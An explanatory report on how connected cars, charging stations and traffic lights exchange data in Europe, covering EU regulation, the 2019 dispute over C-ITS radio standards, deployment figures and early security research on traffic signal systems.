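# Connected cars, charging stations and traffic lights in Europe: safety, liability and data sharing

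## How cars, charging stations and traffic lights are connected

A connected car is a road vehicle that exchanges data with outside systems, including the manufacturer's servers, phone apps, charging stations, traffic lights and sometimes other vehicles. Engineers have worked on such links since the 1970s, but they became common in Europe only in the past decade. *On the road to automated mobility* (2018), a European Commission strategy paper, forecast that every new car would have an internet connection by 2022. Cars also came to depend more on software. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by the EU's member states, the Commission and the EU cybersecurity agency, cites an estimate that the code in a vehicle grew from 100 million to 200 million lines between 2015 and 2020.

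The links carry commands as well as data. A grid company can lower the power of a home charger, the operator of a public charger can stop a charging session remotely, and a manufacturer can change the software of a car parked at its owner's home. Several organisations therefore have some influence over a car, in addition to its driver.

### One car, one day

Take an electric car whose owner lives in a German town near the Dutch border and works on the other side.

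Before dawn, the car is parked at a wallbox, a charger fixed to the garage wall. The owner has set a departure time in the manufacturer's app, which sends it to the manufacturer's back end (the remote servers that a manufacturer or operator uses to monitor and control vehicles or chargers). The back end then sends the car a charging schedule over the mobile network.

Since January 2024, German grid companies have also been able to limit newly installed chargers when the local network is close to overload. They may reduce a charger's power to 4.2 kilowatts for as long as the overload lasts, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, but the German energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023), ruled out switching it off completely. In a June 2023 draft of the rules, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023) estimated that most cars could still charge enough in two hours for a 50-kilometre drive. That fits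 an electric car's normal consumption of about 17 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres, since two hours at 4.2 kilowatts supplies 8.4 kilowatt-hours.

The household can let the grid company control the charger directly, or it can have the company set a cap for all the controllable devices together and let an energy management system in the house divide up the power. With a shared cap, the charger can draw more when the household's own solar panels are producing. Stromnetz Berlin, the city's grid company, says on its customer page *Controllable consumer appliances* that the owner must have an electrician register each such device. The charger also needs a way to receive the limit. Elli, a Volkswagen Group brand, declares that its wallbox has a digital interface with a function for limiting power consumption.

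A traditional traffic light detects cars mainly through wire loops in the road surface. *Intelligent Traffic Control System (iVRI) at traffic lights*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, states that smart lights also use data from apps, which give earlier notice of approaching traffic and help to set the length of the green phase. Another entry in the register lists the inputs as sensors at the junction, vehicles that transmit their location and speed, and navigation apps.

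The equipment at the junction can also send out a signal timing message, which gives the light's current phase and its expected changes. A roadside unit, a radio on or near the light, can broadcast the message straight to cars within range. Alternatively, the data can go over the internet to a service provider, which sends it over the mobile network to the car's screen or the driver's phone. In the Netherlands, a platform called UDAP passes such data between road authorities and service providers. One use, according to the trade magazine Traffic Technology Today, is a service that tells road users how long is left until the light turns green.

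Road users can also influence traffic lights. IamExpat's *Faster green lights for cyclists with new Dutch app* reported that a Dutch cycling app gained a feature in April 2026 that signals a smart traffic light from the cyclist's phone as the cyclist approaches, so that the light turns green sooner. The developers say nobody can trace the signal back to a person or a phone. Such signals change the timing of a public safety device, so it matters who can send them.

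On the way home, the owner stops at a public fast charger. The car and charger exchange data through the cable to determine what voltage and current the battery can take. The car can also identify itself through the connector, so the driver doesn't need a card. A company called the charge point operator runs the station and controls it remotely. The European Union's Alternative Fuels Infrastructure Regulation of 2023 defines a "digitally-connected recharging point" as one that exchanges information in real time, communicates with both the car and the grid, and allows remote control, including starting and stopping the session.

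The driver may well have no contract with that operator. Many drivers buy charging from a mobility service provider, a company that sells access to other firms' chargers. The two companies then exchange the session data and the payment, often through a shared platform. The regulation calls this e-roaming. It also defines smart recharging, in which electronic messages adjust the power in real time, and bi-directional recharging, in which electricity can also flow from the battery back to the charger.

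That night the manufacturer sends the car an over-the-air update, which is new software delivered over a network without a workshop visit. The manufacturer prepares the update and adds a digital signature, a code that lets the car verify where the update came from. The back end sends it over the mobile network or the owner's Wi-Fi. The car checks the signature, installs the software while parked and reports the result. If something goes wrong, the car can return to the earlier version or to a safe state. The same back end typically handles remote commands such as locking, unlocking and starting the car, and it collects diagnostic data.

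An update can reach the software that controls steering or braking. Experts consulted by the NIS Cooperation Group pointed to a gap in how an update's contents are checked. A signature proves who sent the update, but the manufacturer itself verifies what is in it.

| Stage of the trip | What passes | Link | Who operates each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home: schedule | Departure time, charging commands | Mobile network | Manufacturer's back end; owner's car and app |
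| Home: grid limit | Maximum power | Control unit and digital interface | Grid company; household's charger or energy management system |
| Junction: outwards | Current phase, expected changes | Short-range radio, or internet and mobile network | City or other road authority; manufacturer or app provider |
| Junction: inwards | Location and speed | Mobile network or short-range radio | Manufacturer or app provider; city or other road authority |
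| Fast charger: cable | Battery limits, identity of the car | Charging cable | Charge point operator; owner's car |
| Fast charger: control | Start, stop, power level, meter readings | Internet or mobile network | Charge point operator's back end; its charger |
| Fast charger: payment | Session data, price | Internet, often a roaming platform | Charge point operator; mobility service provider |
| Overnight update | Software one way, status reports the other | Mobile network or Wi-Fi | Manufacturer's back end; owner's car |

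### Connection and automation

Nothing in the day described above requires the car to drive itself. A car can be connected without being automated, or the reverse, though public debate often treats the two as one subject, as do official documents with "connected and automated" in their titles.

The usual scale for automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It has six levels:

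- Level 0: the driver does all the driving. Warnings and momentary interventions, such as automatic emergency braking, belong here.
- Level 1: the system either steers or controls speed.
- Level 2: the system does both, and the driver supervises.
- Level 3: the system drives in set conditions, and the driver must take over on request.
- Level 4: the system drives in set conditions and needs no driver while it does so.
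- Level 5: the system drives anywhere and at any time that a human could.

At Level 2 the car may keep its lane and its distance for an hour on the motorway, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving. This is true even when their feet are off the pedals and their hands are off the wheel, according to the chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). The driver must watch constantly and step in as needed. Failing to watch does not move the car up a level, because the level depends on the role that the design assigns to each party. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a text of the standard, gives the example of a driver who neglects the road with cruise control on and "still has the role of driver".

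SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses the term automated driving system, from Level 3 upwards, for hardware and software that perform the complete driving task. Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe state by itself when something goes wrong, since there may be nobody on board who can drive. It works only within its operational design domain, the conditions for which it was designed. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives motorway traffic jams and a particular neighbourhood in good weather as examples. Level 4 covers driverless robotaxis and shuttles, as well as private cars that take over completely on a motorway and hand back control at the exit.

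The levels apply to features, not whole vehicles, so one car may operate at Level 2 on a country road and at Level 4 in a car park. *Automated driving*, an older SAE summary, describes the levels as "technical rather than legal", so a level does not by itself determine who pays for a crash.

The European Commission accepted in 2018 that automated vehicles need not be connected, though it expected connectivity to become a major enabler for them. Intertraffic's *Do autonomous vehicles need connectivity?* describes recent automated cars, including robotaxis, as increasingly standalone, with connections only for functions that are not critical to safety. Supporters of cooperative driving reply that such cars will fall short of their potential. At a junction, for example, an unconnected car has to read the traffic light with its sensors, and WSP's *What is the relationship between connected and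 automated vehicles?* points out that a lorry in front or heavy snow can block their view. A connected car could still receive the signal by radio. This is a good argument for using messages to supplement sensors, but a weaker one for relying on them, because a car that needs a radio message to get through a junction cannot get through those that don't send one.

The opposite case, a heavily connected car with a human driver, is the more common one on European roads and has its own risks. In 2015 researchers remotely took over the steering and brakes of an unmodified passenger car, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The car was not self-driving, but its outside connection gave the researchers a path to its controls.

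### Harm, payment and data

A day like the one above raises the questions of whether a fault or an attack in one part of the system can cause physical harm in another, who pays if it does, and who may see and use the data.

These connections could lead to physical harm in several ways. A false signal timing message could cause a driver, or a car that relies on it, to cross at the wrong time. An attacker who controls a charging system could overcharge a battery until it catches fire. A bad update could change the braking of thousands of cars in one night. National experts working for the NIS Cooperation Group identified 107 risks and scored them for impact and likelihood. Battery overcharging and manipulated updates are among the 14 that scored highest.

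Those scores are expert judgements about what could happen, and the incidents recorded so far have been less serious. The takeovers of vehicle controls in the assessment were demonstrations by researchers, while the real incidents it lists for back ends were mainly thefts or accidental losses of data. The group also concentrated on malicious acts, so its figures barely cover ordinary faults, such as a misconfigured traffic light or a programming error in an update.

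Suppose the car brakes without cause the morning after the update and the car behind hits it. The other driver may blame the owner, who may blame the manufacturer, which may blame the firm that supplied the camera software. If the owner braked because an app showed the wrong time until the green light, the app provider and the road authority may be blamed too. In 2018 the Commission asked who is liable when a driverless vehicle is involved in an accident. Who should pay is not obviously easier to decide in these examples, even though a human was driving.

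By the evening, several organisations hold data about the trip. The manufacturer may hold the car's route and charging times. The charge point operator has the time and place of the fast charge, and the mobility service provider can link that charge to a name and a bill. The traffic light may use data on the car's location and speed near the junction. EU data protection law restricts the use of personal data, while other EU laws require companies and authorities to share transport data so that others can build services on it. Charging data, for example, goes to a national access point, a member state's single portal for finding and obtaining transport data. Some vehicle data, such as traffic flows and aggregated technical measurements, can fall outside the definition of personal data, and the NIS Cooperation Group found no comprehensive framework for sending that kind of data abroad.

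### How EU rules reach the car

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt them. The European Commission's *Types of EU law* distinguishes mainly between regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly and uniformly in every member state. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own national law, generally within two years. The details of these national laws can therefore differ on either side of the border that the car in the example crosses twice a day.

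Much of the technical detail is set out in delegated and implementing acts rather than in the main laws. Parliament and Council can empower the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they can reserve the right to object to such an act or to withdraw the power. The Commission used a delegated act to extend the list of charging data types in the Alternative Fuels Infrastructure Regulation, with newer services such as plug-and-charge in mind. Implementing acts are meant to ensure that a law is applied uniformly across the EU. The Commission used one in 2022 to set specifications for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

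For the car itself the central procedure is type-approval. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) it runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer submits a vehicle type, with prototypes for testing, to the approval authority of one member state.
2. A technical service, a testing body that the authority has designated, carries out the tests.
3. If the type meets the requirements, the authority issues a type-approval certificate.
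4. For the vehicles it then builds, the manufacturer issues certificates of conformity, which attest that each one matches the approved type.

After approval, the manufacturer can sell the model throughout the EU without further tests, according to the European Commission's *Technical harmonisation*. The manufacturer is responsible for the approval and for the conformity of production, even where other firms designed or built parts of the vehicle. A 2013 review found that unsafe and non-compliant products were still reaching the market, and the EU adopted the 2018 regulation in response.

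Many of the technical requirements come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle rules apply well beyond the continent. The EU is a party to the 1958 UN agreement under which countries draw up common vehicle rules and recognise one another's approvals, and EU type-approval law makes such rules mandatory (European Commission, 2014). The most important for connected cars are UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function.

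A certificate of conformity confirms that a car complied with the rules in force when it was produced, but an over-the-air update may change the car's software a month later. UN Regulation 156 therefore requires the manufacturer to operate a certified system for managing updates and to renew that system's certificate at least every three years.

Type-approval also covers only the car's end of each link in the table, while the other end falls under different laws and authorities. Operators of charge points and intelligent road infrastructure come under the NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law for important sectors, which requires them to manage their risks and report serious incidents.

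## From 2010: traffic lights that send messages to cars

The EU adopted Directive 2010/40/EU in July 2010, partly to stop member states from building traffic technology that worked only on their own roads. It is usually called the ITS Directive, after intelligent transport systems, a broad term for information technology in road traffic. The directive lets the Commission write common specifications in delegated acts, but each member state decides whether to install anything. The EU's General Court confirmed this in a ruling cited in *Joint comments by Bulgaria, Denmark and Spain* (Council of the European Union, 2019).

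Emergency calling became the main exception. With eCall, a car whose sensors detect a serious crash automatically dials the emergency number 112, opens a voice connection to the call centre and sends its position, the time and its direction of travel. Someone in the car can also start the call with a button. EU laws of 2014 and 2015 required member states to equip their call centres for eCall and, from the end of March 2018, manufacturers to build it into new types of cars and vans. Every member state has now implemented eCall, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

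Many cars stay in use for twenty years, so any radio built into them can outlast the network it relies on. The first eCall units use 2G and 3G networks, which mobile operators have begun to switch off. The Commission therefore changed the rules in 2024, and since January 2026 call centres have had to accept calls over 4G and 5G as well.

An eCall has one sender and one known recipient. Cooperative intelligent transport systems (C-ITS) are more open, because vehicles and roadside equipment exchange secured, trusted messages with no prior connection between them. A car of any make should be able to read messages from a traffic light in any city without its driver or manufacturer having an account or contract with that city. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.3.2019* (2019), the act at the centre of the 2019 dispute, limits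 C-ITS to this open exchange and excludes similar information that reaches the car by FM radio or through a closed service on the mobile network.

This openness made C-ITS slow to start. A carmaker gains little from fitting a radio before other cars and traffic lights have one, and a city gains little from going first. In 2011 the manufacturers in the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an industry group, said they would begin large-scale deployment by 2015. They missed that date because the main parties had not agreed on a common approach. The Commission set up an expert group in 2014, and 16 member states later tested and harmonised services through a joint programme called C-Roads. The investments came to €199 million, of which the EU paid €107 million.

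In April 2016 the member states' transport ministers signed the Declaration of Amsterdam, a non-binding promise to work towards a common framework for connected and automated driving by 2019. In November the Commission published its C-ITS strategy, which set 2019 as the starting date for mature safety services and called for a legal framework by 2018. Parliament backed the strategy by 633 votes to 43, with 11 abstentions, according to the parliamentary tracking website Parltrack. C-ITS therefore had broad support, and the later dispute was mostly about which radio technology should carry the messages.

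### What the messages contain

Four kinds of message matter most at a junction. The abbreviations in the table are the ones that engineers use.

| Message | Sender | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle status (CAM) | Vehicle | Position, speed, direction, size | One to ten times a second |
| Hazard warning (DENM) | Vehicle or roadside unit | Type of hazard, location, period of validity | When a hazard appears, then repeated |
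| Junction map (MAP) | Roadside unit | Lanes, stop lines, permitted turns | Repeated, though the content rarely changes |
| Signal timing (SPaT) | Roadside unit | Current phase, expected changes | Repeated, with new times as the plan changes |

A car needs both of the traffic light's messages to use either one. Most large junctions have several sets of lights, for example one for traffic going straight on and another for traffic turning left. The signal timing message identifies each set by a number, and the junction map links that number to particular lanes. Without the map, a car could not determine whether a light due to turn green in 24 seconds was the one ahead.

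Hazard warnings work without a traffic light. A car that brakes hard can alert drivers behind it whose view is blocked by a lorry, and a trailer at a roadworks site can signal a closed lane before drivers see the cones. Every message carries a digital signature backed by a certificate showing that it comes from an authorised sender.

The Commission and the industry called the first set of applications "day 1" services. These services give information and warnings, and the driver decides how to respond.

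### Working out a speed advice

One service uses signal timing messages to suggest a speed at which the driver will reach the light on green. The sum is easy if the light keeps to its plan. Say a car is 300 metres from the stop line, the light turns green in 24 seconds and the green lasts 20 seconds. The car must then arrive between 24 and 44 seconds from now:

- To arrive as the green begins, it must average 300 m ÷ 24 s = 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h.
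- To arrive as the green ends, it must average 300 m ÷ 44 s = 6.8 m/s, or 24.5 km/h.

Any average speed between 24.5 and 45 km/h will do. A driver with traffic behind is unlikely to want to approach a light at 25 km/h, so a system might well show 45 km/h.

But many lights adapt to traffic. If a bus approaches on the side road, the controller may hold that road's green for it, so that the car's green begins 5 seconds late, after 29 seconds. A car that has followed the 45 km/h advice still arrives after 24 seconds and meets a red light. To arrive on green, it would have needed an average speed of at most 300 m ÷ 29 s, or about 37 km/h. If the green still lasts 20 seconds, the lowest average speed that works falls to 22 km/h.

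The junction can send a correction, but it has to arrive early. If it reaches the car after 14 seconds, the car has covered 175 metres and must slow to an average of 30 km/h to cover the remaining 125 metres in 15 seconds. After 20 seconds, the car has 50 metres left to cover in 9 seconds, an average of 20 km/h, so the driver might as well stop.

A more cautious system could aim for the middle of the green. The car would average about 32 km/h, arrive after 34 seconds and get through even with the 5-second delay. The drawback is a slower approach whenever the light keeps to its plan.

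The message format allows for some uncertainty. It gives the earliest time at which a phase may end and has optional fields for the latest time, the most likely time and the confidence in that estimate. However, a range wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty can leave very few speeds to recommend. If the 20-second green might begin at any point between 24 and 40 seconds from now, a car is certain to meet a green light only if it arrives in 40 to 44 seconds, which means driving at 24.5 to 27 km/h.

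A road authority can make the advice more reliable by fixing the plan some seconds ahead, but the light then responds less to the traffic it detects. This choice is awkward for smart lights like the Dutch ones, because the better they respond to the people who signal to them, the harder their next change is for everyone else to predict.

For a driver who watches the road, a wrong advice costs little more than a stop, since the lamp overrides whatever the screen shows.

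### The 2019 dispute over the radio

On 13 March 2019 the Commission adopted a delegated act meant to start large-scale deployment that year. Installing C-ITS would have been voluntary, but anyone who did so would have had to join a common security system and follow the act's standards, so that all C-ITS devices in the EU could exchange messages with each other.

The act combined two kinds of communication, which the Commission called a hybrid approach. Urgent short-range messages would use ITS-G5, the European vehicle radio standard derived from Wi-Fi. Less urgent information could travel further over existing 3G and 4G networks. A review clause allowed for adding other technologies later, including LTE-V2X, the short-range radio in the rival C-V2X family, which derives from mobile phone technology.

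The European Commission expected benefits of €78.9 billion and costs of €19.1 billion between 2020 and 2035. If a later law required manufacturers to equip all new cars, it expected benefits of €128.9 billion and costs of €32.3 billion. About 90 per cent of the costs would come from equipping vehicles. The benefits would come mainly from fewer accidents, lower fuel costs and shorter journeys, but few people had yet bought the technology when the Commission made these forecasts. The Commission's internal review body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, approved the analysis with reservations. It thought the case for regulating in steps was unclear, and that the Commission had not explained why it left concerns about pedestrians and cyclists for later.

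ITS-G5 and LTE-V2X both link vehicles directly, without a mobile mast in between, using the same frequency band around 5.9 GHz. They differ in how they share the channel. An ITS-G5 radio listens until the channel is free and then transmits. LTE-V2X divides the channel into short time slots on a common clock, and each vehicle reserves slots for its regular messages. Both could carry the same hazard warning, but a receiver built for one cannot decode the other's signal.

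The dispute was about the short-range link, since the Commission's act already used mobile networks over longer distances. Much of the press misleadingly presented it as Wi-Fi against 5G, but the C-V2X radio that its backers wanted to deploy in 2019 was based on 4G.

ITS-G5 split the car industry, including German carmakers. Foo (2019), reporting for Reuters, listed Volkswagen, Renault, Toyota and the chipmaker NXP among its supporters. BMW, Daimler, Ford and the PSA Group were on the other side, along with Deutsche Telekom, Ericsson, Huawei, Intel, Qualcomm and Samsung. Many of these companies had products or patents at stake, so their technical claims about each other's radios call for some caution.

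Supporters of the act argued mainly that ITS-G5 could be used immediately, since it was already tested and on sale. Violeta Bulc, then the EU's transport commissioner, added that it was cheap and almost free of patents. About 25,000 people were dying on Europe's roads each year, and Bulc did not want to wait three or four years for an alternative. "We have technology that can be deployed now and can save lives," she said in an interview quoted in RCR Wireless' *Wi-Fi edges European fight over driving tech, despite noisy 5G rearguard*.

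The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Adopt the Delegated Act on C-ITS* went further and claimed that C-ITS could not be deployed at all without a regulatory framework, but carmakers and road authorities later deployed it without one.

The telecoms industry answered that Europe was about to lock itself into an old radio technology while other markets moved on. Associations of network operators, equipment suppliers and carmakers pointed out in an open letter, ETNO, 5GAA and GSMA's *Europe should avoid a false start on C-ITS* (2019), that 14 manufacturers in China had announced C-V2X for as early as 2021. Ford planned it for all new American models from 2022, and Toyota had paused its plans for the Wi-Fi-based radio in the United States. Mats Granryd, the head of the mobile operators' association GSMA, told Parliament that ITS-G5's underlying standard was worse on security, reliability,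 range and delay. The Commission said it had chosen ITS-G5 for its maturity, so the two sides were partly judging the technologies by different criteria.

The associations also argued in the letter that manufacturers could help protect pedestrians and cyclists by building C-V2X into smartphones. The Commission conceded in its own impact assessment that none of the day 1 services was aimed specifically at protecting either group, which was a real gap in the act. But the smartphone solution was a prediction by the industry that hoped to supply it, and the Commission considered such services too immature to include in the specifications.

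Supporters and opponents disagreed most about the review clause. Supporters said it proved that the act was open to any technology. *C-ITS delegated act*, a statement from the car parts suppliers' association CLEPA, called the act technology neutral. CLEPA's members sold equipment for both standards. Opponents replied that any new technology would have to be compatible with the ITS-G5 devices already on the road, and that C-V2X could not be. Granryd compared this to putting a DVD into a VHS player.

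I think the opponents were right about the clause.

The Commission acknowledged that the two radios could not communicate, so a manufacturer that preferred C-V2X would in practice have had to install and pay for both. But under the neutrality that the opponents wanted, BMW and Volkswagen could have chosen different radios. Their cars would then have been unable to warn each other directly, and a city would have needed two radios at each traffic light to reach them both. The open letter asked the Commission to support both technologies but did not explain who would make it possible for cars with different radios to communicate.

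### How the Council blocked the act

In April 2019 Bulgaria, Denmark and Spain also raised legal objections and asked the Council's Legal Service for a written opinion. Their first complaint was about procedure. The ITS Directive required an impact assessment before the Commission adopted specifications, yet the Commission adopted the assessment and the specifications on the same day. It had refused a national expert's request for the draft assessment, and at the last expert meeting it showed parts of the draft act on a screen and forbade anyone to photograph them.

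The three governments also questioned whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. They suspected that choosing between competing technologies was an essential matter, which a delegated act may not settle. They also objected that the Commission had appointed itself to run parts of the security system. It alone could have declared an emergency and then imposed interim measures that changed how the rules applied.

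On the choice of technology, the Commission had written in its impact assessment that a strong majority of national experts agreed that clear EU specifications were necessary for interoperability. The Council of the European Union circulated this passage with the complaint. The Council's Legal Service delivered its opinion on 14 June. It expressed doubts about the act's scope and technological neutrality, according to *Council of EU's Legal Service has doubts about deployment*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. No court examined these doubts, because the act never took effect.

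The act would have become law unless Parliament or the Council objected. Parliament's transport committee voted for an objection on 8 April by 16 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt objection to delegated act*. A committee can only propose an objection, and the full Parliament needed an absolute majority of 376 members to adopt it, according to Agence Europe's *Uncertainties before the vote in the European Parliament*. On 17 April, Parliament rejected the objection by 304 votes to 207, in favour of the Wi-Fi side, RCR Wireless reported.

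The Commission's April 2026 report nevertheless states that Parliament and the Council both objected, and the staff document published with it, *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026), repeats the claim. Both documents are wrong about Parliament, which did not object. Parltrack's *Deployment and operational use of cooperative intelligent transport systems*, a copy of Parliament's procedure file, lists the act as "not objected by Parliament", and Telecompaper's *European Parliament allows Wi-Fi connected car standard to move forward* (2019) reported the same outcome the day after the vote. The Commission may have confused the committee's vote with the full Parliament's.

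That left the Council, which had given itself two more months to decide. On 26 June, seven delegations intended to object, four supported the act and many others were undecided, according to the Council of the European Union's *Decision to raise objections to the delegated act* (2019). On 4 July, the member states' ambassadors found a majority against it. Reuters (2019) counted 21 opposing countries, including Germany, France and Italy.

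The 21 governments that objected were exactly the number required, so the act would have passed if one of them had changed its mind. An objection to a delegated act needs 72 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, which meant 21 of the 28 states at the time. Agence Europe's *EU Council postpones its decision on deployment of cooperative intelligent transport systems* gave the correct figure of 21. RCR Wireless gave 16, which is the threshold under the 55 per cent rule for votes on a Commission proposal.

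Agence Europe's *EU Council confirms objection to delegated act* (2019) reported that the Council formally objected on 8 July 2019. The Council can only accept or block a delegated act as a whole, so its objection blocked the specifications for the services as well as the passages on the radio.

The car and telecoms association 5GAA (2019) welcomed the decision as support for technology neutrality. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, worried about a long delay. In *Setback for quick adoption of EU connected vehicle and infrastructure standard* (2019), it also pointed out that the act would not have required anyone to fit the equipment, and asked for safety messages to become compulsory in new vehicles.

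### A second attempt

Parliament and the Council revised the ITS Directive in November 2023 and gave member states until 21 December 2025 to write the changes into national law. The revision added rules on the security of C-ITS and on interim measures in emergencies. Bulgaria, Denmark and Spain had argued in 2019 that the Commission could not grant itself an emergency power, and the legislators provided for one in the revised directive. The directive also makes it compulsory to provide certain road and traffic data, and it keeps a clause on liability.

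It now also defines C-ITS as systems that exchange secured and trusted messages. Some member states concluded that services they had been running as C-ITS no longer qualified, because their messages lacked this protection.

The European Commission then returned to the specifications in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 12 November 2024 establishing a working programme* (2024), which sets out its plans for 2024 to 2028. The plans include specifications for the security system, for harmonised services and for C-ITS that supports automated driving. The work covers all types of vehicles and road users, including bicycles, motorcycles and road workers, and so includes groups that the 2019 act largely left out. The programme also includes a possible extension of eCall to lorries, buses, motorcycles and tractors.

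The programme sets a non-binding timetable of 2024 to 2027 for C-ITS and commits the European Commission to new specifications only "where necessary". A first workshop with governments and industry took place in June 2025, and in April 2026 the Commission still listed the supporting study for that year. The equivalent study for the 2019 act took about 15 months, so adoption by the end of 2027 looks possible but tight.

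In September 2025 C-Roads, a platform of road authorities, published the first release of a harmonised communication profile, working with the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, which includes vehicle manufacturers. A profile specifies which options in the technical standards everyone will use, because two devices that follow the same standard but use different options may be unable to communicate. The first release covers ITS-G5.

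In practice, much of Europe now has an arrangement close to the one the Council blocked. Many operational services combine ITS-G5 with mobile networks, as planned in the 2019 act, but they do so by voluntary agreement. Manufacturers can still choose C-V2X for short-range radio, although a car with only that radio could not receive messages directly from an ITS-G5 traffic light.

### Equipment and benefits so far

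Around 5,900 C-ITS roadside units were in place at the beginning of 2026, according to C-Roads figures published by the European Commission. About 3,900 of them were on the trans-European transport network, the EU's network of main routes. C-ITS services covered 32,700 kilometres of that network, including 12,000 kilometres with mobile services only. Authorities had also registered more than 4,200 units on warning trailers and in public transport, emergency and maintenance vehicles.

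Excluding the mobile-only stretches, there are 3,900 roadside units for 20,700 kilometres of road, or one every 5.3 kilometres. A unit's radio typically reaches a kilometre at most, so a car on a "covered" road will be out of range for much of the journey. That may still be enough for a warning ahead of known roadworks.

The figures also do not include a count of traffic lights that send messages. Motorways make up much of the trans-European network, and they have few traffic lights. Only about 2,000 roadside units are on other roads, and the Commission does not count those at junctions separately.

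National approaches differ a good deal. Flanders reported full coverage of its main roads through mobile networks alone, and Wallonia reported the same through a paid service from a private provider. Slovenia reported full deployment of day 1 services, with roadside units on 40 per cent of the network and mobile connections on the rest. Several countries had pilots but reported zero coverage.

Volkswagen has gone further than any other carmaker in adopting ITS-G5. It began fitting the radio to the Golf at the end of 2019, a few months after the Council's objection, and the company puts the total at over two million cars. This figure doesn't measure how often the radio has prevented a crash. The EU has roughly 250 million cars, so by that count fewer than one in a hundred has the equipment. If equipped cars were spread at random, the chance that two cars meeting on the road could exchange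 messages would be around 1 in 15,000. Roadworks trailers and traffic lights are more useful at this stage, because each one can reach every equipped car that passes.

Evidence of benefits is much thinner than evidence of deployment. Member states could report changes in travel time, crashes and emissions for 2025, but they did not have to, and only some did. Their figures cover intelligent transport systems in general, including electronic signs, speed cameras and better signal control. None isolates the effect of messages sent to cars. For travel time they reported the following:

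| Place | Reported change in travel time |
|---|---|
| Finland | 0.6% shorter |
| Latvia | 1.1% shorter |
| Greece, East Attica | 10% shorter (41 to 37 minutes) |
| Greece, Aegean motorway | No change on a 135-minute stretch |
| Italy | About 20% shorter |
| Poland, Gdynia | 19.5% shorter for all vehicles, 9% for public transport |
| Poland, Katowice | At least 15% shorter |
| Poland, Tarnów | 39% shorter (42 to 25 minutes) |

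The large gains mostly come from particular cities or stretches of road, where a new system may have replaced poorly adjusted signals. The Finnish and Latvian results are probably a better guide to the gains likely across a whole national network. Even these results compare conditions before and after installation, and traffic may have changed for other reasons in the meantime.

The crash figures have the same weakness. Finland estimated that its systems had cut crashes causing death or injury by 20.6 per cent on its main roads, from 678 to 538. It attributed a 4.4 per cent reduction to traffic management and information, the category closest to C-ITS. Speed cameras and signal control accounted for 7.2 per cent on the roads studied, and driver support systems in vehicles for around 10 per cent. Latvia reported 22.8 per cent fewer crashes in 2024 than in 2023, but a difference between two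 years could have many causes. In Slovenia, deaths on the main network fell from 14 to 7 between 2019 and 2024, while serious injuries rose from 44 to 48.

Estimated reductions in carbon dioxide emissions ranged from 0.7 per cent in Finland to 4 per cent in Latvia, and Italy estimated a 10 per cent reduction in pollutant emissions. The spread of electric cars makes such effects especially hard to isolate.

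The Netherlands, which has some of Europe's most extensively connected traffic lights, had no specific data on how they affect travel time. It instead submitted a survey in which 70 per cent of respondents believed that digital travel and route information had shortened their journeys. Dutch congestion had worsened considerably over the previous two years, mainly because of roadworks and rush-hour traffic.

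## From 2014: false messages, tampered signals and signed certificates

A traffic light that changes its signals for approaching buses or bicycles relies on a sensor or message to detect them. For decades this was mostly a wire loop in the road, which people could only trick in person. Radio and internet links made it possible to try to trick the lights from a distance, and from 2014 onwards researchers showed that this worked on several systems in daily use.

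### The Michigan test

*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) was the first public security evaluation of a traffic signal system in use. A road agency in Michigan with just under a hundred signals gave the researchers access to its network and equipment. Its junctions were far apart, so the agency had linked them by radio instead of cable.

The radio links had no encryption, and the devices still had their factory usernames and passwords. The controller, the roadside computer that sets the lights, had a known software flaw that its manufacturer had fixed in a newer version. Anyone who got into the network at one point could send commands to every junction on it. With the agency's cooperation, the researchers changed the lights on command at one real T-junction.

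The researchers believed that other signal networks would have similar flaws, partly because an earlier study had found comparable problems in another manufacturer's road sensors. That is plausible, but they tested one American network and did their field tests at one junction. The agency could also have easily removed much of the risk by changing most of the passwords and switching on encryption that the radios already supported.

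The controller's manufacturer replied that it had followed the accepted industry standard, and that "it is that standard which does not include security". Although this was a poor defence of the product, it described the problem fairly, because a city that bought standard equipment had no reason to expect better security. Within the month, the US Federal Highway Administration's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) alerted transport departments to the findings and pointed them to known ways of securing the link between a control centre and its roadside equipment.

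### Why the lights rarely all turn green

The researchers could change the lights in Michigan, but the equipment would not let them show green in conflicting directions. A separate device, the malfunction management unit, sits between the controller and the lamps. It holds the permitted combinations of lights as physical wire links on a circuit board, and it works as follows:

1. The controller orders certain lights to come on.
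2. The unit compares the order with the combinations on its board.
3. If two greens conflict, or a yellow or red phase is too short, the unit overrides the controller and puts the junction into a fixed safe state. At the junction in the test, this meant flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side road.
4. The junction stays in that state until a technician resets it at the cabinet.

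European controllers must also guard against conflicting greens, under the safety standard EN 12675.

An attacker who controls the lights remotely cannot rewire the circuit board, so they can usually choose only among combinations that are safe in themselves, such as red on all sides or a very short green. Such an attack is much more likely to cause delays than a collision.

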